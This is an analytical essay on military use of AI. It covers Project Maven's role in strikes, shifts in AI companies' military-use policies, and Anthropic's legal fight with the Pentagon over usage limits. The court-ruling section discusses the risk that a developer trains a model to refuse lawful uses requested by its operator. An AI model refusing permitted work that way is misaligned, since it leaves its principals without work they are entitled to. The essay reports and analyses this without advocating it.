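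It is reasonably well established that the wrong label came from an intelligence database and existed before the war, and that Maven supported nearly all the American strikes. Maven may well have passed that label to the people who approved this strike, but that would not mean it created the label, and nothing published shows that software picked the school. Mistakes of this kind are also older than AI. In 1988 an overwhelmed crew on the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

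Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires of an attacker. This judgment doesn't depend on what the software did. Albergotti notes that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, so the precaution would have taken little effort.

The Pentagon has released very little. It opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the intelligence part was delayed. In early July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost at once that something had hit the school site. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers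 demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

### Whether faster analysis protects civilians

There is a good argument that such software can protect civilians. Analysts who see 4 per cent of the footage will miss a family that appears only in the other 96 per cent. Predator video saved women and children during the 2002 raid in Afghanistan because someone was watching it, and software could watch far more. The Minab note strengthens the argument, since fused systems are meant to connect things like an analyst's remark and a target record. Albergotti also argues that AI comparing old and new satellite pictures would probably have noticed the school.

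Palantir makes the general claim too. It told Shabibi's investigators that Maven's technology is "critical" to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". It supplied no figures, and those gathered by others give the claim little support.

Some of them concern accuracy. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told the paper that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. These numbers are old for a fast-moving technology, and the current system may be much better. They also don't measure how well a person does with the software's help, which is how the military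 says it uses Maven.

The only before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports counts from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
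| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If the toll per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, roughly 35 reflect the greater number of strikes and 19 the higher toll per strike. One would expect a tool for finding targets faster to increase the number of strikes, but the rise in deaths per strike is harder to reconcile with the claim that the tool made strikes more careful.

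But neither rise is good evidence against the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Commanders there no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians, and officers further down the chain could approve strikes. Those changes could fully account for both rises. The early models were also poor, with detection rates below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, so they may have had little influence on any strike.

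A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same place and under the same rules, but the military can't supply the data. Late in 2024 it accepted that an American strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when the group and The Independent asked whether AI had been involved, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes used it. Without a record of which strikes used AI, neither Palantir nor its critics can show how the system affects the number of civilian deaths.

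Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks the record matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the choice. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing routines will repeat those assumptions faster. He told O'Connor that software could help prevent such deaths, but that militaries don't get features that do so because they rarely ask for them.

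## Successive versions of AI companies' military-use policies

In March 2018, Google assured reporters that its work on Project Maven was non-offensive, but it had published no principles against which anyone could check that promise. It wrote some later that year, after its staff protested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also put limits on military use into their terms, and all four companies have since loosened their limits. Most of the texts are dated, so readers can compare versions to see which words were removed and what reason the company gave.

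### Google's list of refusals

In its 2018 principles, Google named four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy. The first was technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The second was weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. The third was surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and the fourth was technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google said it would continue other military work, including cybersecurity, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

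Peter Asaro, an academic who had helped write a letter urging Google to stop developing military technology, called its weapons pledge "really strong", according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. He thought the surveillance clause left too much room for interpretation, because norms differ between countries and Google did not say whose norms it meant. The weapons clause was also open to interpretation. The principal purpose of software that draws boxes around trucks in drone video is labelling, and lawyers could argue over whether it directly helps to injure anyone.

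On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the list with three general headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress.

| Subject | 2018 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Kept, as a test for each project |
| Weapons | Will not design or deploy | Gone |
| Surveillance | Will not design or deploy if it violates accepted norms | Gone |
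| International law and human rights | Will not pursue technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Work will "stay consistent with" them |
| General tools or custom work | A factor in weighing a project | Kept as a factor |

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post mostly about the company's annual report. They argued that AI had grown from a research niche to become as widespread as mobile phones, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. They wrote that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". They did not mention the two deleted promises. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that when the news agency AFP asked about the promises, a spokesperson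 pointed to the same post.

Google's new principles promise "appropriate human oversight", as quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). The earlier pledge on weapons described Google's own conduct, so a critic could test it by asking what Google had built. Testing the new promise requires somebody to decide first how much oversight is appropriate.

In March 2026 Google began supplying AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for unclassified work across the Pentagon's workforce of three million (Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026)). On 27 April it signed an amendment extending its contract to classified work, which it confirmed to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026)). The Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government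 purpose". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Google among eight companies with such arrangements.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a clause in Google's deal with the Pentagon says its technology "should not" serve mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons unless people suitably supervise and control it. Legal experts told Nolan that this places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The clause replaces Google's earlier "will not", which bound the company itself, with advice to its customer. Read literally, the qualification about oversight might apply to mass surveillance as well as to weapons.

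In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review (Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*). That fits the last row of the table. A drone swarm is custom work with an obvious purpose, unlike Gemini, which is a general tool. Google could perhaps have signed the Gemini deal even under the 2018 weapons clause, by arguing that a general model's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. If so, the clause would have mattered most for custom projects, and Google withdrew from the only such project on record even though the clause had been deleted.

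### OpenAI, from "military and warfare" to targeting

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a broader ban until 10 January 2024. Its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its products, prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* compared that text with its replacement. The new policy told users not to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned the military.

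OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He later gave a second reason, that the company hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and wanted "the ability to have these discussions".

In its public log of policy changes, OpenAI describes the January 2024 revision as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service, but does not mention that it removed a ban on military use. The claim about clarity has some merit. The old policy listed military use under physical harm, so a lawyer could not be sure whether it covered software that finds flaws in an army's own network. But a single sentence permitting cyber defence would have settled that and left the rest of the ban in place. The old text was clearer on the simpler question of whether an army could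 be a customer.

In October 2024 the White House issued a memorandum on using AI for national security, and OpenAI (2024) published its position the same day. OpenAI's examples were protective or administrative, such as defending networks with DARPA and cutting paperwork at USAID. Possible later uses were translation, logistics and the study of civilian harm. OpenAI repeated that nobody was allowed to use its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

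Six weeks later OpenAI and Anduril, an American defence technology company, announced a partnership to "detect, assess and respond to" drone attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*, 2024). They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats so that the models could quickly sort urgent data and reduce operators' workload. In Anduril's announcement (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work would protect American military personnel.

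Stopping an attacking drone is protective use as defined here, and it was a good example for a company to choose. But it is hard to reconcile with a rule against destroying property, since a drone is property. Anduril's announcement also listed "legacy manned platforms", meaning crewed aircraft, as part of the threat. Helping to shoot one down may be entirely justified, but it uses force against the crew.

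By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned the "development, procurement, or use" of weapons and, separately, any national security or intelligence use "without our review and approval". In under two years, OpenAI had gone from banning military use, to not mentioning it, to requiring its own approval for national security and intelligence use.

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published principles for national security work. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) explains that David Kris, a national security expert, helped to run the process and gave his independent judgment, and that staff took part in listening sessions. The company gave defensive reasons for the timing, saying that it was expanding its work on cyber defence and biosecurity with allied governments.

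OpenAI's principles extend well beyond defence. The company will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or official oversight. But targeting is "not categorically disallowed". OpenAI gives closer scrutiny to systems that automate much of the targeting process, depending on how near they come to the use of force. It also rejected a fixed line between offence and defence, arguing that the same operation can count as either, depending on its purpose and context.

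That last argument is sound, as the dispute over strikes on Iranian launchers shows, but a company that drops the line also loses the most obvious point at which to ask whether a protective tool is being used for a different purpose. OpenAI has replaced the line with "targeting" as its review trigger, the event that obliges an institution to examine a system again. That trigger would catch a model that ranks launch sites for attack, but it might miss one that only summarises reports for the person doing the ranking.

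Applying three versions of the policy to five hypothetical requests makes the change easier to see. The entries are interpretations of the wording, because OpenAI has not ruled on these examples.

| Request from an army | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 | From 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in its own network | Doubtful | Allowed | Allowed |
| Translate captured letters | Barred | Probably allowed | Allowed |
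| Track incoming drones for a gun crew | Barred | Doubtful, but OpenAI took on similar work that December | Allowed |
| Rank launch sites for a strike | Barred | Barred on a plain reading | Possible after closer scrutiny |
| Let a drone choose its own targets | Barred | Barred | Not excluded if people set the type of target, the area and the time limit |

The bottom right entry is based on OpenAI's sentence about human judgment, which does not require a human decision on "every discrete system action" as long as people make informed decisions about the conditions in which the system operates. This makes sense for defense, because an operator facing a mass drone raid, like the one at the imaginary air base, cannot approve each shot. But the same sentence also covers a drone that hunts for vehicles across a valley for an hour.

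The July wording is looser than that of a May 2026 letter from OpenAI to the human rights group Amnesty International. In the letter, OpenAI (2026) named three limits on its work with the Pentagon, including "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". That restriction is part of its Pentagon agreement, and OpenAI regards it as consistent with the July principles. OpenAI also said publicly in February that it would supply its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, which would make them hard to put inside a weapon. But a customer with a different contract would have to rely on the July text.

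Some clauses became stricter over the same period. The July principles describe mass domestic surveillance in detail and rule out using AI to infer people's sensitive traits and then disadvantage them. OpenAI's current policy requires the company's approval for law enforcement uses as well as national security uses.

### Separate terms for governments

Comparing the published versions of a policy can miss terms that apply only to some customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, retains the ban on developing and using weapons, but a new paragraph lets OpenAI grant chosen partners exceptions to certain restrictions, case by case. The weapons rules are unchanged for ordinary customers, but a defence ministry may be working under an exception that has not been made public.

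OpenAI expects its decisions on such requests to build up like "case law". Courts publish their judgments, but OpenAI promises to share these precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations. Over time, past approvals could come to set the real limits, even if the published principles don't change.

Anthropic has one usage policy for commercial customers and another, with fewer restrictions, for the partners that supply its Claude models to the Pentagon. The second policy became public through litigation over the company's 2026 contract dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that by January 2026 this policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and "offensive cyber operations". Those operations range from reading an enemy's messages to destroying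 a power station, and the latter is offensive use.

The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for a clause allowing all lawful uses, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but refused to drop these two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first reason weakens as models improve, and the second would lose most of its force if Congress updated the law. Neither change would weaken Anthropic's other argument, that abandoning the limits would betray its founding purpose.

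The licence terms for Meta's Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited military and warfare uses. On 4 November 2024 Meta announced an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, giving logistics, tracking terrorist financing and strengthening cyber defences as example uses. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had already adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta cannot see how people use Llama on their own computers, so the ban had mainly restrained those who chose to obey it. The exception lifted the ban for American contractors, who were the most likely to have obeyed it.

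### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of its skill at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. This narrow defensive release is a test of whether companies inevitably loosen their restrictions.

Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in a program and work out what those flaws would allow an intruder to do. They differ only in the last step, when the defender repairs the flaw and the attacker exploits it. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, the model helps attackers more than defenders, and whether the programme is protective depends almost wholly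 on who has access.

Drift in this case would mean that a partner had used the model to break into someone else's network, or that Anthropic had supplied it to an armed force for attack. Neither is documented in what is known of the programme. Access to similar capabilities did widen within about two months, when Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Its safeguards, which passed some requests to a weaker model, were meant to keep people from using it to attack.

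The next change may be harder to notice because it could come through a company's Pentagon terms, without anyone editing a policy. In August 2026 the court in Anthropic's case observed that the government was discussing work with the company on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts", but did not say whether these were defensive. Anthropic's Pentagon terms had already allowed offensive cyber operations with its other models, so putting Mythos under the same terms would permit its use for attack. This has not been shown to have happened.

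### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) published an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". They said they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

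AI companies' policies mostly set rules for customers, while this pledge mainly covers the robot makers' own conduct. A customer can therefore defeat its purpose by mounting a weapon on a robot, without any signatory breaking the pledge. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia displayed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back, and news reports noted its resemblance to a Unitree model. If it was one, whether Unitree kept the pledge depends on what it knew about the buyer, and the pledge's qualifier "when possible" makes that hard to judge.

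The pledge has not kept guns off robots of this kind, but the Cambodian case does not prove that a signatory broke it. The letter created no inspector or penalty. Few outsiders see the other five makers' sales contracts, so a lack of complaints about those makers would be weak evidence that they had kept the pledge.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

The companies' main argument is that armed forces will use AI anyway, so democracies should have good models with limits attached. OpenAI told Amnesty that military use was becoming unavoidable and that the question was how to reduce harm. The argument has considerable merit. DJI could not ground Russia's camera drones without grounding Ukraine's, and an AI company that refused every army would likewise refuse an army defending its own cities. A blanket ban on military use would also prevent analysts from using the models to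 find out why civilians died.

Hassabis and Manyika's argument supports selling to democracies, but it does not explain every deletion. Google's 2018 principles already allowed work on cybersecurity and search and rescue, so Google did not need to remove the weapons clause to do that work. The view that democracies need good weapons too would explain the removal. That is a respectable position, and Hassabis and Manyika could have stated it outright.

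Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept in 2024 that OpenAI had replaced a safety standard with a legal one. Much of warfare is lawful, so a rule against illegal use excludes little of it. She also thought that language models were too inaccurate for war. That objection is weaker now because models have improved greatly, although Anthropic still made a similar argument about lethal autonomous warfare in January 2026. Her point about legality matters more now, because the Pentagon wants to be allowed all lawful uses.

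The main disagreement is whether the law is a good enough limit. Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google over its Pentagon deal, objected in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the government had called it lawful to kill more than 150 people in boats off Venezuela. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy personal data from brokers and feed it to AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. OpenAI replies that elected institutions should set the limits, because nobody elected OpenAI, and it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This reply is fair but would be stronger if Congress were acting, and in April 2026 Axios found lawmakers far from passing any such safeguards.

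Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI for decades, objected on different grounds. She told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone would let a company support the command systems around a weapon and still claim to have no part in it. Maven supports her point, since its software can nominate a truck for attack without being part of the bomb. OpenAI's July principles partly address her objection by treating targeting as close to the use of force, but they require scrutiny of that work, while her argument would support refusing it.

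Competition between the companies may explain these changes better than any of their stated reasons. Meta's exception, the Anduril partnership and Google's deletion all came between November 2024 and February 2025, as one would expect if each company feared losing government work to the others. But all three also followed the White House memorandum of October 2024, which invited such work, and the dates alone cannot separate the effect of competition from that of the government's invitation.

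In Nolan's report, a Google researcher worried that broad contracts would become normal and hard to tighten later. After a public outcry, OpenAI added explicit language on domestic surveillance to its Pentagon agreement within days of announcing it, but none of the four companies has restored a general ban on military use after giving one up.

### Why permission is not use

A policy text is good evidence of what a company permits on a given date, but customers may start using a product for military work before the policy allows it, or only some time after. The Intercept's review of custom chatbots in January 2024 suggested that American military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI had lifted its ban on military use only days before, so some of them had probably started while it was in force. Google, by contrast, was still turning down work on drone swarms a year after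 it deleted its weapons clause.

Technical limits can also prevent a use that a contract allows. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that models like Gemini were too large and slow to run aboard a drone. A contract that allows such a use may therefore have no practical effect until a smaller model can run on one.

Anthropic's Pentagon policy is a purely contractual limit. The company cannot enforce it technically and has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic does not receive the scores. The policy bans lethal autonomous warfare and permits offensive cyber operations, but that does not show whether anyone has attempted the first or carried out the second.

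The Pentagon publishes some figures on AI use, but they reveal little about what the military uses AI for. It reported that 1.3 million people had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months, sending tens of millions of prompts. If the total was 50 million, each person sent about 38 on average, or fewer than two a week, which suggests routine work such as drafting memos. But 1,000 prompts about whom to bomb would make up only 0.002 per cent of that total. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 31 August that the military had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work. This again established who could use it and on which network, but not for what purposes.

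Evidence of how a military uses an AI model has to come from logs, officials or people who were present. OpenAI's principles list audit logs, read by government overseers, as one possible safeguard for high-risk work, and acknowledge that the company may have limited visibility in sensitive settings. More than a year after the Pentagon added Claude to Maven, an official described the model's part in targeting at a conference. Anthropic's commercial usage policy would not have told readers the terms of that use in the meantime, because it did not govern it.

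## Contracts and court rulings on limits to military use

A company's usage policy limits a customer only if the customer accepts it, usually as a contract term. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to stop accepting such terms from AI companies. Anthropic refused to drop its last two terms, and the Pentagon twice declared the company a supply chain risk, each time under a different law. One federal court struck down the first declaration, and another upheld the second.

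### When a buyer keeps to a limit

A buyer can break a contract that forbids a use, but most buyers keep their promises, out of habit or because their lawyers insist. The Pentagon has many lawyers. Whether a buyer gives in to the temptation to break a term depends partly on how likely the seller is to find out and how much the buyer would lose if the seller ended the deal.

Suppose a forbidden use is worth 3 to an army, and the army would lose 20 if the seller discovered the breach and withdrew its product. If the seller would discover one breach in twenty, the expected loss is 1, so the army does better to break the term. If the seller would discover two in five, the expected loss is 8, and the army does better to comply. But if rivals sell something almost as good, the army might lose only 5 when the seller withdraws. The expected loss then falls to 2, and the army again does better to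 break the term.

Anthropic was badly placed to discover whether the Pentagon had breached its limits on the use of Claude, which were purely contractual. According to undisputed evidence cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic trained the model and handed it to the Pentagon or a contractor, who tested it and ran it on their own systems. After that, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off, so it would have had no access to the records if an agency had used Claude to watch millions of Americans.

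Even so, the limits probably had some value. Officials who planned to ignore them would have had little reason to spend months trying to remove them, unless they objected mainly to the principle that a supplier could set limits at all.

### From agreement to refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months. Throughout that time Anthropic's terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not treat the bans as a security risk.

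That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for anything lawful. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, politely exchanged draft clauses by e-mail. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him that officials wanting an exception to a red line would have to call the company in real time. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael understandably took it as a claim to the power to approve military operations, since an officer under attack cannot wait for a company's reply.

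On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic had already been negotiating such a clause for its own contract.

Six days earlier, American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the appeals court's opinion. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor that runs Maven, about the use of Anthropic's technology in the capture. Michael wrote that an executive's questions about a military operation raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use. The Pentagon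 counted the questions as a reason to exclude Anthropic, though a seller that cannot see how a buyer uses its product has few ways other than asking to learn whether a limit has held.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as dangerous and the second treats it as essential.

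Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The designations

The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth barred anyone doing business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. The war on Iran began the following day, when Claude was reportedly still part of Maven.

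A seller's last resort when a buyer breaks a contract term is to stop supplying the product. Trump's threat made doing so risky for Anthropic. In a Pentagon memo dated 2 March, Michael also cited the possibility that Anthropic would cut off the Pentagon by disabling its software as the main reason to consider the company dangerous.

Hegseth signed the formal decisions on 3 March under Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

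The 2018 Act sends legal challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Lawfare explains. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her main findings were that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition, that the government had punished it for speaking, and that officials had skipped required steps.

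Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, such as planting bad code, but not an open refusal to accept a contract term. On her reading, a supplier doesn't become a potential enemy of the United States by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly.

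The government's evidence had also shrunk to officials' distrust of the company. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. By the summer the government no longer defended that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and the government did not dispute that Claude was as safe as any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

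Lin found that the government had lost trust in Anthropic because of the company's public statements. The limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and the talk of supply-chain risk began only after the press reported the dispute. Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance" and attacked its ideology. The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused privately. But its lawyers argued in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract allowed, which suggests that signing would not have ended the dispute.

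The government's procedural errors were clearer. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found no evidence that he had. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

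Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor, so it could lawfully have dropped Anthropic on 27 February and bought from a company that accepted all lawful uses. Under her ruling, the government may stop buying from a seller that insists on limits, but it may not punish the seller by driving away its other customers.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April, the judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation during the case, signalling which way they were leaning. They weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against court management of military purchasing during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new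 red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On 25 September the court upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Under that law the threat can come from "any person" who might "manipulate" the way a product works and so "deny" the buyer some use of it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, ruled that this person need not be an enemy. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why".

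Anthropic had shown that it could not control a model remotely once the Pentagon was running it. But Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions, because AI improves quickly and the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", as the opinion put it. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, so it could build its own view of proper use into a model before handing it over. That would deny the Pentagon a function without any sabotage.

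This reasoning applies to every AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. A defender of the ruling could answer that Anthropic had told the Pentagon which lawful uses it opposed, which gave officials a specific reason to expect refusals. That is a fair reason to prefer another supplier, but it is harder to see why disclosing a limit should make a company a greater security risk than a rival with the same undisclosed reservations.

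| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | The 2018 Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the act must be hostile | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Needed before the decision | A chance to reply afterwards was enough |
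| Less drastic measures | No sign that Hegseth considered any | Hegseth could choose "a clean break" |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the laws involved. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, and the government had argued along the same lines, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The courts also reviewed different acts, since Lin considered angry posts by the president and Hegseth, while the D.C. Circuit considered a formal exclusion. By then Anthropic had received the supporting papers, replied to them and been denied reconsideration in June.

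But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, even though both relied heavily on what appears to be the same memo by Michael, which complained about the contract terms and Anthropic's statements to the press. Katsas attributed the Pentagon's action to Anthropic's refusal to drop the terms, while Lin attributed it to the publicity. Lin had the better evidence on timing, since the terms alone had bothered nobody for two years. In Katsas's favour, the Pentagon had never before asked Anthropic to drop the terms, so it had no earlier refusal to react to.

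### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought that the 2018 Act did not cover Anthropic. Because the word "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only acts meant to subvert or deceive. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

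She also predicted that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. As a prediction about bargaining, this seems right. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the full set of measures challenged in California would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, at least ten times as much. Few companies would keep a limit that could cost them that much, even if they believed in it.

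The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, wrongly reports that Henderson, in her dissent, thought Anthropic fit the definition. The same page has a useful docket, which shows that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in mid-November. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been waiting for the Washington ruling. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, predicts years of appeals in both cases.

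The exclusion under the 2018 Act is in force for now, but its practical reach is less clear. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department gave a narrow account of the Section 3252 designation in the California case, saying that defence contractors could keep using Claude for other customers and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. If the danger was a poisoned model, code it wrote would seem to carry some of the same danger.

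### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted the term that Anthropic had refused, which allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). OpenAI says it still has more safeguards than Anthropic had, because it does not depend on the contract's wording alone.

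| | Anthropic's terms in January 2026 | OpenAI's published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A list of restrictions, most of which Anthropic offered to drop | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law |
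| Where the model runs | On systems that the Pentagon or its contractors control | In the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| What the company can see | No direct view of use | Whatever its classifiers and security-cleared staff can see |

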